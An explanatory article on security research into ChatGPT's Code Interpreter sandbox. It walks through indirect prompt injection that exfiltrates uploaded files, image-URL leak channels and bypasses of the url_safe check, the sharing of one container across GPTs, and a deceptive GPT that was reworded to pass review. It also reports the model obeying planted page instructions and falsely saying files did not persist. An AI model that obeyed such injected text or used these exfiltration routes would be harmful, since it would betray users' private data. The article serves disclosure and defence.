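# Johann Rehberger on file exposure and isolation in ChatGPT's Code Interpreter

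## What is Code Interpreter, and what is its sandbox meant to protect?

Code Interpreter is a feature of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT that lets its language model write and run Python code, often on files the user has uploaded. The code runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep the code away from systems and data outside it. If a user uploads a bank statement or a customer list, whether the file stays private depends partly on the sandbox and partly on what the rest of ChatGPT does with the file's contents.

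Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported two problems with ChatGPT in November 2023. He showed that a web page could make ChatGPT send away a file its user had uploaded. He also told OpenAI that all the customized versions of ChatGPT one person used shared a single container, the isolated Linux environment that serves as Code Interpreter's sandbox. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) collected his findings on ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude, Google Bard and other products, and argued that prompt injection, the weakness behind them, has no deterministic fix.

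The feature has had several names. OpenAI launched it as Code Interpreter in 2023, and OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ* still calls it the "Advanced Data Analysis model (formerly known as Code Interpreter)". Newer help pages mostly use "data analysis". The software developer Simon Willison proposed "ChatGPT Containers" because the feature no longer ran only Python. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (2026) describes getting it to run Bash commands and programs in ten other newly supported languages. Rehberger kept the original name.

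### From upload to answer

When a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales figures to ask which products did best, ChatGPT starts a container. Sean Park explored this sandbox from inside a chat and described its design in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 paper for the security company Trend Micro. The container uses Docker, a common tool for packaging isolated Linux environments, and runs the Linux distribution Debian 12. It is managed by Kubernetes, software for handling large numbers of containers. Inside the container, a small web server built with the FastAPI framework transfers files and code to and from OpenAI's servers. The spreadsheet is stored in the directory /mnt/data, along with any files ChatGPT creates for the user.

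The language model runs outside the container. It writes Python code, perhaps to load the sheet and add up revenue by product, and OpenAI's servers pass the code to the web server in the container. A Jupyter kernel then executes it. Jupyter is notebook software popular with data analysts, and its kernel keeps its state, so a table loaded in one step is still in memory at the next. The output returns to the model by the same route. If the code fails because a column has an unexpected name, the model reads the error message and writes a corrected version. Martin Breuss describes this loop in *OpenAI Code Interpreter*, a short reference entry. The user then gets an answer, perhaps with a chart. Park could observe the processes inside the container directly but had to infer how OpenAI's servers were arranged around it, so that part of the description is less certain.

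Whatever the code prints therefore leaves the container and becomes part of the conversation. Without that output, ChatGPT could not use the code's results to answer a question. But once the code has printed ten rows of the spreadsheet, those rows are in the chat as well as in /mnt/data, and the container does not isolate the copy in the chat.

Park found that the container resets when the user's session ends, though a session can last several hours. According to Breuss, the containers that developers use through OpenAI's API expire after twenty minutes of inactivity.

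Other copies of the file can last much longer than the container's copy, so an empty /mnt/data does not show that they are gone. According to OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT now automatically saves eligible uploads to a storage area named Library, except in temporary chats. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not delete a file saved separately in Library, so the user has to delete that copy too. Ordinary chats stay in the account until the user or a workspace policy deletes them. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations and for chats it has already de-identified. In Enterprise workspaces, some files that are not saved to Library can expire after 48 hours.

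### What OpenAI treats as normal

Anyone can ask Code Interpreter to list its directories or show its running processes, and it usually will. This looks like a serious vulnerability to someone with a background in web security, because running arbitrary commands on a company's server is normally among the worst things an outsider can do.

OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, excludes code execution inside the sandbox and describes it as "an intended product feature". In *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, from November 2024, Willison quoted the rules and found them more useful than the official documentation. Researchers who think they have broken out of the sandbox must submit the output of `uname -a`, a command that prints details of the operating system. If it shows kernel version 4.4.0 with a build date in January 2016, they are still inside. The user name `sandbox`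 is another sign of this.

Paul McMillan, who helped build the feature, explained the reasoning in comments on the forum LessWrong. McMillan wrote that OpenAI did not intend the Python interpreter or the model to be a security boundary, and that the container holds nothing private or sensitive, "including the code we use to operate the service". Users are meant to explore the container, much as they would a virtual machine from a cloud provider.

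Park starts from a similar premise, that attackers rarely want the code and data that make up the sandbox. In Park's threat model, an attacker may want to steal or alter the user's conversations, ChatGPT's stored memories about the user, and uploaded documents. The two accounts are consistent if McMillan was thinking of a fresh container, since a container holds private data belonging to the user once somebody has put, for example, a payroll file in /mnt/data. The bounty rule and McMillan's comments mainly concern what a user's code might do to OpenAI's machines, and leave open what code the user never wanted might do to the user's own files.

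### GPTs and knowledge files

That gap widened in November 2023, when OpenAI introduced GPTs. A GPT is a customized version of ChatGPT that one person builds and others can use. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, the builder writes instructions that apply to every conversation and can attach up to 20 knowledge files of up to 512 MB each for reference. The builder also chooses the GPT's capabilities, such as web search and "Code Interpreter & Data Analysis", and can define actions, which connect the GPT to outside services.

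A user who opens a stranger's GPT is talking to a model that follows the stranger's instructions while working with the user's files. OpenAI tells users in *GPTs in ChatGPT* that builders cannot view individual conversations. According to the same page, however, when a GPT uses an outside service, relevant parts of the user's input may go to that service, and OpenAI does not audit what happens to them there. Depending on the setup, ChatGPT may ask for approval before sending anything.

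GPT builders also have confidential material to protect. A consultant might attach a price list or an internal handbook as knowledge, expecting the GPT to draw on it without handing over the whole document. This was risky with Code Interpreter enabled. Rehberger reported in *ChatGPT*, an Embrace The Red post on isolation between GPTs, that ChatGPT copied a GPT's knowledge files into the container as soon as the tool ran.

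OpenAI is phasing out GPTs in favor of plugins, which also combine instructions, reference files and connected apps. Personal accounts can no longer create GPTs, though existing ones still work. The standard retirement date for GPTs in affected Enterprise workspaces is December 11, 2026.

### Three boundaries

Three boundaries matter to the privacy of a file in Code Interpreter, and they can fail independently.

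Most obviously, the container separates one user's account from another's. McMillan and Rehberger both report that each user gets a separate container, so one customer's code should not be able to reach another customer's /mnt/data. If this separation failed, strangers could gain access to a user's files. The bounty rules provide for reports of code running outside the sandbox, which could lead to such a failure. Neither of Rehberger's November 2023 findings involved such an escape.

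The boundary between the container and the internet determines whether code can send a file out by itself. OpenAI currently promises in *Data analysis with ChatGPT* that the Python environment "cannot make external web requests or API calls". Park observed the same block in 2025. Willison found that, as of January 2026, the container still could not make outbound requests, but it could now install software packages through a proxy, an intermediary server run by OpenAI, and a tool named container.download could fetch files from the web into it.

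A download can also leak data if the requested address contains it, because the owner of the receiving site can read the address. Willison tried to make ChatGPT request such an address with container.download, but the tool rejected it because the address had not previously been viewed in the conversation. He thought the design was probably safe but wondered how it would do against an experienced security researcher. That level of confidence seems right, since he ran only a few informal tests.

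In July 2026, Willison noted that switching ChatGPT's mobile app from "Chat" to "Work" gives the user a container that can access the internet. OpenAI's statement about the data-analysis environment should therefore not be assumed to apply to every container ChatGPT can use.

OpenAI's descriptions are less clear about the boundary between one user's GPTs. McMillan described a design with at most one sandbox per user. This is reasonable when the user is the only person giving instructions, since there is little need to isolate users from their own files, but it becomes a problem when the same user runs GPTs by several builders, one of whom may be malicious. OpenAI says on its data-analysis page that the environment can use files "made available to the session", but does not define there where one session ends and another begins.

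### Why confining the code is not enough

A sandbox restricts what code can reach. It does not check whose wishes the code carries out, and prompt injection exploits exactly this.

Rehberger defines prompt injection as the mixing of trusted and untrusted data in the text that an application sends to a language model. That text may include the developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a web page, and an attacker who controls any part of it can try to override the rest. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who might try to get a chatbot to reveal its developer's hidden instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a document. The user is then the victim and may never see the attacker's text.

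The security company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, by Rehberger's account, and Willison named it later that year. The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field of a web form, such as the one for a name. Rehberger thinks the comparison is misleading in one respect, because developers have precise guidance for preventing SQL injection and nothing comparable for this weakness. They can send commands and data to a database separately, so that it never treats a name as a command, but a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. This is what Rehberger means by the lack of a deterministic fix. Training and filters may make an attack fail more often, but a developer cannot guarantee that it will always fail.

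OpenAI's later policies are consistent with that view. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty, inviting reports of third-party text that hijacks a user's agent (a version of the model that acts through tools) and makes it leak sensitive information. To qualify, the attack has to work at least 50% of the time, a threshold that makes sense only if success varies from one attempt to the next. Jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own content rules, are out of scope. When OpenAI does offer a deterministic protection, it restricts the tools instead of trying to make the model immune. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an optional setting that disables certain features an attacker could use to extract data and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages.

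The sales spreadsheet is still in /mnt/data when the user asks ChatGPT, in the same chat, to summarize a web page. The page contains instructions written by an attacker, and the model follows them, writing Python that opens the spreadsheet and prints its contents. This code could be identical to code the user asked for ten minutes earlier. It runs under the same restricted account, opens a file it is allowed to open, and makes no network request. The container doesn't stop the code because it stays inside the sandbox and breaks none of the container's rules.

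The spreadsheet's contents are now in the conversation. To steal them, the attacker still needs an outbound channel, a way to send data from the chat or the container to an outside party. Rehberger's paper lists several that researchers have found in chatbots and similar products. An application may automatically load an image from an address to which the model has appended private data, fetch a preview of a link, or display a link for the user to click. Tools that browse the web or send email can also carry data out. These channels can operate in the user's browser or on other servers, where a ban on network requests from the container has no effect. A malicious GPT doesn't need the injection, since its builder writes the instructions that the model is supposed to follow.

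## How could a web page take an uploaded file, and what did OpenAI do about it?

On November 10, 2023, Rehberger posted a demonstration on X in which ChatGPT sent the contents of an uploaded file to an outside server. Windows Central's *ChatGPT's new code interpreting tool could become a hacker's paradise. Here's how* quotes his caption, which jokingly invited readers to paste the link into their own ChatGPT.

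The user uploaded a file and then pasted a link into the chat. ChatGPT opened the page and followed the instructions Rehberger had put there. It read the file, encoded the contents as part of a web address on the attacker's server, and requested that address.

That request was enough to complete the theft. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses people request. The attacker only had to read the log. An address can't contain spaces or line breaks, but standard codes can replace them (a space becomes %20), so a short file of passwords can become one long, valid address.

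The attack needed both browsing and Code Interpreter. *awesome chatgpt code interpreter experiments*, by the developer SkalskiP, includes a copy of the hidden instructions OpenAI gave the model in 2023, which show that the container already blocked web requests. Code Interpreter could therefore open the file but couldn't send it. The browsing tool could fetch the hostile page and request the attacker's address, but it couldn't read /mnt/data. The language model could use both tools, and it copied Code Interpreter's output into a request made with the browsing tool.

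The sandbox's network block worked, but the data left by a route that the block did not cover. Windows Central was wrong to blame the sandbox itself when it wrote that running code in one "heightens the chances" of a theft.

OpenAI had foreseen that web pages might contain instructions. In the text that SkalskiP copied, OpenAI told the model to notify the user immediately if a page contained any, show them, and ask whether to follow them. If OpenAI still used that wording in November, the model did not follow it. The model received both the rule and the attacker's page as text, and nothing outside the model enforced the rule.

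### Piltch's tests

Avram Piltch, a journalist at the technology site Tom's Hardware, tried the attack. He uploaded a text file containing a fake password and a fake API key, the kind of code that lets a program use an online service on the key owner's account. Programmers often keep such credentials in a file next to their code, and might upload that file when they ask ChatGPT for help. Piltch then built a weather forecast page and planted instructions for ChatGPT in it. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's Python code writer has a major security hole*, the instructions were to encode the data as one long line of text and send it to a server he controlled.

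It worked, and it also worked with a CSV file, a common format for spreadsheet data. So the risk extended beyond programmers to people who uploaded spreadsheet data, for example to chart their sales figures.

The results varied over several days of testing. Griffin (2023), in *OpenAI’s latest updates introduce a huge new security risk*, reports that in some sessions ChatGPT refused to load the page or to transmit the file's data. In others it produced a link containing the data, and nothing left the chat until Piltch clicked it. The press accounts give no success rate, so the tests show that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed. An attacker could still tolerate a fair number of failures, because a planted page can stay online and the attack can be tried again each time a visitor asks ChatGPT to open it.

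Piltch himself acknowledged, in a passage quoted in Paubox's *Security concerns over ChatGPT update*, that the attack works only if the victim pastes in the address of a page containing a malicious prompt. TechRadar pointed out that the attacker also cannot choose whose files to take, and gets only those of the person who pasted the link.

Piltch replied that the page need not look hostile or even belong to the attacker. An attacker could add instructions to a trusted site through a user comment or an infected plugin in the software that runs the site, or could talk the victim into pasting a link. He argued that ChatGPT should not follow instructions it finds on a web page, however far-fetched such an attack seemed.

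Later research made the scenario look much more plausible. For *HackedGPT* (2025), researchers at the security company Tenable set up blogs and left instructions in the comment sections. When they asked ChatGPT to summarize a post, the model that does its browsing followed those instructions. They then removed the need for a pasted link by creating a website on an obscure subject, waiting for search engines to index it, and asking ChatGPT an innocent question about the subject. ChatGPT found the site and the instructions on its own. The security company Radware showed in *ZombieAgent* that a document can also carry the instructions, so that the user delivers the attack by sharing a file.

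Tenable's attacks took chat history and stored memories, and Radware's also took data from connected services such as Gmail. Neither company showed a file being stolen from Code Interpreter. The attacks are still relevant to Piltch's argument, because the objection was about how hostile instructions reach the model, and that step is the same whatever the attacker wants to steal.

### Images that carry data

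By the time of the November demonstration, OpenAI had known for seven months about a closely related way to get data out of ChatGPT. ChatGPT writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that can include an image by giving its web address. When an answer included an image, the user's browser fetched it automatically. An attacker who could inject instructions could have the model add private text to the address, and the browser would send that text with its request without the user clicking anything.

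Roman Samoilenko found this at the end of March 2023. Willison (2023) described Samoilenko's version on April 14. It used a one-pixel image and a website that secretly added instructions to any text a visitor copied, so the visitor would paste the attack into ChatGPT without noticing.

Rehberger found the problem independently and reported it to OpenAI on April 9. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, a 2023 post, he showed that a website could trigger the leak directly when ChatGPT read it through a plugin, an add-on that connected the chatbot to outside services. He extracted text from earlier in the conversation, including a dummy secret. OpenAI told him that displaying images in this way was a feature and that it planned no changes.

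Microsoft received a report of the same flaw in Bing Chat. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft applied a fix in May 2023 using a Content-Security-Policy, a standard website setting that restricts where the browser may load images from. OpenAI could have narrowed this channel in a similar way without making the model any better at resisting hostile instructions, so the difficulty of preventing prompt injection doesn't easily explain its inaction that spring.

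Web addresses are an awkward way to move a large amount of text. Rehberger described a way around this in September 2023 in *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, published on Embrace The Red. His injected instructions had ChatGPT use whatever suitable plugin the user had enabled to record the conversation. Depending on the plugin, the result was a document, a diagram, a QR code or a video with the chat in its subtitles. The plugin stored the result online and returned a link, so usually only that link had to be sent through the image address. Rehberger sent OpenAI a draft of the post on September 23 and received an automated response.

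These posts showed that chat text could be stolen. In principle, the image channel could also have carried file contents that Code Interpreter had printed into the chat, but Rehberger did not test this in these posts. The direct evidence about uploaded files comes from his November demonstration and from Piltch.

### url_safe

OpenAI added a check on image addresses in December 2023. The day before Rehberger noticed the change, he had used a malicious GPT in a live demonstration to take a consenting volunteer's conversation. He described the check in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT web app now sent the image's address to an OpenAI service named url_safe, which classified it as safe or unsafe. If the address was unsafe, the browser did not request the image, so the attacker's server received nothing.

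OpenAI did not publish the criteria. Rehberger tested them with 36 image addresses on his own website, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them loaded. He could see no reason why the image for "a" passed and the one for "d" did not. Using the addresses that worked, he had ChatGPT send the word "hi" to his server, one request per letter.

Nine working addresses can form 81 ordered pairs, more than enough to represent 36 characters, so in the theoretical best case an attacker could steal a 20-character password with 40 requests. Rehberger counted it as an obstacle that browsers keep copies of images they have already loaded and may not request them again, and another that requests can arrive out of order. If each address works only once and the order is lost, the attacker learns only which of the nine images the browser requested. That gives 512 possible combinations, too few to identify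 even two characters. This kind of leak could reveal a short code or the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a contract mentions a certain company, but not the contents of a spreadsheet.

The larger gap was in the iOS app, which didn't have the check at the time, so the original attack still worked there in full. The check ran inside the web app, so OpenAI had to add it separately to every other version of ChatGPT. Rehberger recommended moving it to OpenAI's servers, where it would protect every app at once, and limiting how many images a single answer could load. On December 21, Willison (2023) called the fix "half-baked" and predicted that a creative attacker would get data past it.

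Rehberger's December test also covered only images, so it did not show whether the browsing tool would still request a URL containing a file's contents, as it had in November.

### Trusted sites

As Willison had predicted, there were ways around url_safe. Rehberger reported several to OpenAI in October 2024 and presented bypasses at the Black Hat Europe security conference that year. The check treated some well-known domains as safe, including windows.net, where Microsoft hosts its customers' cloud storage. Anyone can open a storage account there and read the log of requests to it. An attacker could therefore have ChatGPT send data to their storage account and collect it from the log, without having to extract it one letter at a time.

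In 2025 Rehberger found that some of these bypasses still worked, and published one in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. By then ChatGPT was placing excerpts of a user's recent conversations in the hidden text that the model reads at the start of a chat, so a single injection could take material from earlier chats as well as the current one. The injected instructions could come from a web page or a PDF. Rehberger again extracted chat history rather than an uploaded file. He had asked OpenAI about the status of the fix several times over the previous month but got no update, and he left the attack prompt out of his post.

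Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* describes another flaw that Tenable had meanwhile found in the same check. url_safe always approved addresses at bing.com. Bing gives each search result a bing.com link that forwards the visitor to the actual site, so any site in Bing's index had an approved address. Nobody can alter these links to add data, so the researchers had Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet and leaked information one letter at a time by having ChatGPT load the matching pages in order. Tenable reported this on December 10, 2024, and asked for updates six times up to March 4, 2025. OpenAI had not fixed the problem when Tenable published its advisory.

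According to Rehberger, improvements OpenAI made around August 2025 stopped the attacks he had shown. By the time Radware did its work, ChatGPT would open an address only exactly as it had received it. Radware's researcher Zvika Babo got around this by supplying ready-made addresses, one for each character, with numbered variants to keep the characters in order. The numbering removed much of what had made such leaks impractical in 2023. Babo also sent the requests through OpenAI's servers, which was more reliable than having the user's browser load images. He reported the attack on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16.

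### OpenAI's current rules

In January 2026, OpenAI publicly described a stricter version of the check. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. If it hasn't, ChatGPT either looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites partly because many such sites forward visitors elsewhere, a behavior Tenable had exploited.

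The new rule would probably have stopped Rehberger's original demonstration. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats addresses that the user enters as safe, so it would still load the pasted page, and the page's instructions would still reach the model. But no crawler could have seen an address containing the text of a private file, so ChatGPT should not request that address silently. The check applies to the address regardless of where the data in it came from, so it should protect a spreadsheet as well as a chat.

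The check protects less well against an attacker who spells out data using a separate web page for each letter. Those pages can sit on the public web for months before an attack, and then all of their addresses pass. Rehberger noted that OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper. A large website may already have enough indexed pages to serve as an alphabet, or even as a vocabulary of thousands of words. He suggested that ChatGPT should refuse to visit the same address twice in a session, which would slow such leaks but not stop them. He also worried that some OpenAI developers might not know about the check and would build features without it, as had happened when the iOS and macOS apps lacked url_safe.

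OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how the company has since extended the same check to page visits in its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits by its Deep Research tool. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. When an attack does fool the model, ChatGPT shows the user what it is about to send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. In some of Piltch's sessions the data also left only after a click, but a warning now tells the user what the click might give away. The post cites an article that Rehberger published in April 2023, the same month he reported the image channel.

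Users who want stronger protection can turn on Lockdown Mode, which began reaching personal accounts, including free ones, in June 2026. It restricts browsing and stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. It also makes Deep Research and agent mode unavailable. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page acknowledges that hostile instructions can still arrive in a stored page or an uploaded file, and they can still distort an answer.

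OpenAI rightly does not promise that Lockdown Mode stops every leak. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported in November that a flaw in ChatGPT's preview of HTML, the code behind web pages, had let crafted content send chat data out despite the restrictions. OpenAI has patched the flaw. Checks on web addresses also don't stop data from leaving the container by other routes. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* describes one that existed even though OpenAI had blocked the container's direct internet access.

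## What could one GPT see of another's files, and how did OpenAI respond?

Rehberger also found in November 2023 that each user had one container, which ordinary ChatGPT shared with every GPT the user opened that had Code Interpreter enabled. All of them could read and overwrite the files in it. Rehberger told OpenAI early that month and described the problem on Embrace The Red more than 90 days later. He writes there that Google's chatbot Bard is "now Gemini", so the post probably dates from February 8, 2024, when Willison noted the new name, or soon after.

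Part of this was already known. *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter*, a LessWrong post based on about 20 hours of experiments in May 2023, showed that a file saved in one chat could appear in another chat by the same user, even though the model's responses firmly stated that nothing was kept between conversations. McMillan replied that files on disk could overlap when a user had several sessions open, while the rest of each session's state stayed separate, and agreed that this was "a bit surprising" but wrote that it had no security impact.

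That was a fair judgment before GPTs existed, but OpenAI kept the single container when it introduced them six months later.

### Two chats and one file

Rehberger uploaded a test file in an ordinary ChatGPT chat, then asked for a list of the files in /mnt/data and for the container's hostname, the name that identifies the machine. He then opened a GPT built by someone else and asked for the same two things. The hostname was the same, and the list included his test file, although he had never given it to that GPT.

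The hostname alone would be weak evidence, since OpenAI could have given every container the same name. The file is stronger evidence because the second chat never mentioned it, so nothing in that conversation could have led the model to list it. The user could also see the code that produced the list in ChatGPT's interface. OpenAI could in theory have been copying files between two containers with the same name, but a single shared container, which McMillan had described, explains both results more simply.

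Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, confirmed the finding with a slightly different test. They opened several GPTs that had knowledge files, one after another, and listed /mnt/data in each. The listing in the last GPT they opened showed the files of all the others.

Su and colleagues confirmed that different users' containers were separate, so the flaw did not expose one user's files to another user's container. A stranger could reach a user's files only through a GPT that the user chose to open.

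### A finance file and a stranger's GPT

Rehberger's example was a personal finance CSV. Suppose someone uploads a year of bank transactions to ChatGPT and asks what they spent the money on. Half an hour later, they open a GPT, made by a stranger, that plans budget vacations.

The stranger's instructions could tell the model to look in /mnt/data and print any spreadsheet it finds. The user might notice "Analyzing…" while the code ran, but might also expect a budget planner to run calculations. The transactions would then be in the vacation GPT's chat, even though the user had shared them only with ChatGPT.

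The builder can't read that chat, so the GPT still has to send the data out. In November 2023 it could have used an action or the image channel, which OpenAI only partly closed with url_safe that December. In *GPT in Sheep's Clothing*, Antebi, Azulay and colleagues (2024) built a GPT named Psychology that offered emotional support and forwarded users' messages to an outside server. ChatGPT asked for permission before making the request. The researchers thought users would be unlikely to open the request and read its contents, but did not test this on real users.

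Actions later became better suited to stealing files. OpenAI's *GPT Release Notes* record that from April 8, 2024, GPTs could include files created by Code Interpreter in POST requests, a standard way of sending data to a web server. If a copy of an existing file counted as a created file, a malicious GPT could have sent the whole spreadsheet at once. Rehberger's post predates this change, so he did not test it.

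Stealing the CSV therefore required four things:

- The container had to be still running, with the file in it.
- The GPT had to have Code Interpreter enabled.
- The GPT had to be malicious, or an attacker had to hijack it through prompt injection.
- The GPT needed an outbound channel.

Users had little control over when the container reset. It reset after some idle time, but Rehberger could not tell exactly when, and a command he had used to force a reset no longer worked.

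Rehberger's video shows a GPT gaining access to the file but not sending it to an attacker, so the complete theft is an inference from separate demonstrations. The inference is fairly safe, because he had already built a GPT that sent data out, and file contents printed in a chat are text that could be sent the same way.

Tampering needed no outbound channel. Suppose the vacation GPT changes each monthly rent payment from $1,500 to $150 and saves the file under its old name. The user then returns to the first chat and asks whether they can afford a car. If the original table is still in that chat's memory, the answer may be correct. If Code Interpreter reads the file again, the year's spending comes out $16,200 too low. The code and arithmetic would be correct, so the user would have little reason to suspect the file. Comparing it with the original on their own computer would reveal the change.

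What an attacker would gain from this is less clear, unless they knew what the user planned to do with the analysis. Rehberger also warned that one GPT might influence another by writing files. For instance, a malicious GPT could have left an indirect prompt injection in /mnt/data for ChatGPT to read later.

### What happened to knowledge files

The shared container also exposed files that the user had not uploaded. Once a GPT had run Code Interpreter, its knowledge files were in /mnt/data, where the user's other GPTs could read them.

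A company might build a private GPT for its staff and attach an internal handbook. If an employee used that GPT and then opened a stranger's, the stranger's GPT could read the handbook. Even if the company's GPT refused every request to reveal its files, the second GPT could read them directly from the container the two shared. Su and colleagues pointed out that a user could exploit this deliberately by opening a well-protected GPT and then a badly protected one of their own. Rehberger advised builders with private knowledge files to turn Code Interpreter off, which kept the files out of the container.

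A GPT's own users could often get its knowledge files without any of this. On November 10, 2023, within days of the launch of GPTs, The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) reported that users only had to ask politely. Among other files, people obtained a spreadsheet of technology salaries that the company Levels.fyi had attached to its GPT. By November 14, OpenAI had added a warning for builders that users could download files if Code Interpreter was enabled.

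OpenAI blocked such downloads, but the block was easy to get around. In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that only the builder could download an original knowledge file directly, while other users got an error. But if code in the container first copied the file, users could download the copy. The researchers tried this on 450 randomly chosen GPTs and obtained files from 284 of the 296 with Code Interpreter enabled and from none of the other 154.

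That result strongly supports Rehberger's advice to builders, although turning Code Interpreter off protected only the original files, and a separate search tool could still expose their text. In the GPTs that Shen and colleagues examined, the search tool sent the contents of 55.3% of the knowledge files to the user's browser, where anyone monitoring the connection could read them.

Telling the GPT to keep its files secret was less reliable. Shen and colleagues tested three such instructions, both alone and with three ordinary sets of GPT instructions. One worked perfectly alone but failed completely when combined with any of the ordinary sets. The most explicit one, which banned downloads and copying, worked best, but a quarter of the files still leaked in one case.

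It is less clear how far OpenAI regards this as a flaw. *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell* (Figueroa, November 2024) described access to a GPT's instructions and knowledge as intentional, part of OpenAI's commitment to transparency, and the company's bug bounty does exclude code execution inside the sandbox. But OpenAI blocked direct downloads, which suggests that it did not want every user to have the files. According to InfoQ (2024), it also said that it had patched a leak of GPTs' files and instructions found by the security company Adversa AI. More likely, OpenAI wanted some protection for knowledge files but did not promise builders that it would work.

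GPTs' files remained exposed well after the isolation fix. In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) report a 100% success rate in extracting knowledge files and custom tool details from leading GPTs. The fix may still have worked, because a user can ask a GPT for the files in its container even if every GPT has its own.

### The Thief

The attack on the finance file depends on someone publishing a malicious GPT and getting people to use it. Rehberger built one in November 2023 and named it The Thief. He explained in Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents* that it posed as a tic-tac-toe partner. Before the game it asked for the user's email address, supposedly to personalize the experience, and for a password as part of a "security process", as quoted by SecurityWeek. It then sent the answers to his server by loading a hidden image.

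OpenAI checked GPTs before publication and rejected the first version of The Thief for breaking its brand and usage guidelines. The GPT's instructions contained words such as "steal" and "malicious". Rehberger reworded the instructions, and the GPT passed. He could have made it public, and it might then have appeared in the GPT Store, but he restricted it to people with the link.

The Thief took what people typed and did not use the container. Stealing files would have been easier in one respect, because a GPT with access to the shared container did not need to ask users for anything. The Thief had to persuade them to type a password into a game, and many would refuse.

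Antebi and colleagues also got several malicious GPTs working, although OpenAI's checks flagged and removed some of their attempts. Neither project shows how common such GPTs were. Su and colleagues checked 1,000 GPTs from the store for malicious redirects and found none, but did not report checking whether any read a user's other files.

Rehberger reported The Thief to OpenAI on November 13. OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable" and did not answer two follow-up inquiries. He published his account on December 12, and OpenAI began checking image addresses within days.

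His post gives no reason for the closure. The most likely reason is that OpenAI had already decided in April not to change how ChatGPT displayed images. *New Important Instructions* (Rehberger, 2024), a set of slides from April 2024, compares how companies had responded to the image problem by November 2023. It lists Bing Chat, Claude, Google Bard, Discord and two cloud services as fixed, and ChatGPT as "won't fix". The Thief had given OpenAI a new reason to reconsider, because the attack no longer needed a hostile web page. It had also shown that the publishing check was easy to pass. Closing the report left both problems unanswered.

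### Six months to a fix

OpenAI took the shared container more seriously, at least at first, and confirmed to Rehberger that it was a security problem. When he later asked about its status, he received no answer. He published his findings after 90 days, a common deadline in the security industry for fixing a reported flaw, and the test still worked that day.

The one change he had noticed in the meantime was that Code Interpreter was now off by default in new GPTs. This helped builders who didn't need the tool avoid exposing their knowledge files by accident. It did much less for the person with the finance CSV, since the builder of a malicious GPT could turn the tool on. Many ordinary builders kept it on as well. In data from July 2024, Shen and colleagues found Code Interpreter enabled in 83,208 of the 154,870 GPTs with knowledge files, or about 54%.

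The first of Rehberger's two recommendations to OpenAI in November was to give every GPT session its own container, which would have removed the flaw directly. He had the impression that Google's Bard already shared no container state between chats, which suggests that separating sessions was practical for a large chatbot.

The second was to scan GPTs for hidden or malicious instructions. Antebi and colleagues later tested a simple version of this by giving ChatGPT the instructions, files and actions of their own malicious GPTs, and it identified the attack every time. It did less well when reviewing transcripts of the conversations, where it missed the attacks that stole information. These were small tests on GPTs known to be malicious, so they give little indication of how often a scan would flag harmless ones. Scanning could also miss carefully worded malicious instructions, as The Thief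 had shown. Separate containers would protect the files whether or not OpenAI recognized the GPT as malicious.

Rehberger mainly advised users not to upload sensitive files and to be careful with other people's GPTs, especially those with Code Interpreter. He suggested using ChatGPT Classic, which lacked Code Interpreter, for work that did not need the tool. Users could also ask what was in /mnt/data and have Code Interpreter delete their files when they finished. Since they could not reset the container themselves, deletion was the most useful of these steps for someone who had already uploaded a bank statement. They had to delete the file before opening a stranger's GPT, and they would only know to do so if they knew that the GPT shared a container with the chat where they had uploaded it, which nothing in the chat made obvious.

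OpenAI addressed the flaw in May 2024, about six months after the report. The only source is a one-sentence update to Rehberger's post, in which he does not explain what OpenAI changed or say whether he repeated the test. OpenAI does not appear to have published an account of the fix. Its release notes for GPTs list one change for that month, which allowed actions to return up to ten files per request, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

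OpenAI may have given each GPT its own container, as Rehberger recommended, or separated the files in some other way. Park's 2025 description of the sandbox explains how one container works, which does not show whether two GPTs share it. Repeating Rehberger's test would show whether a GPT can still see a file from an ordinary chat. If the file were missing but the hostname still matched, that would suggest that OpenAI had separated the storage but kept the shared container.

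## Is a separate container enough to keep files private?

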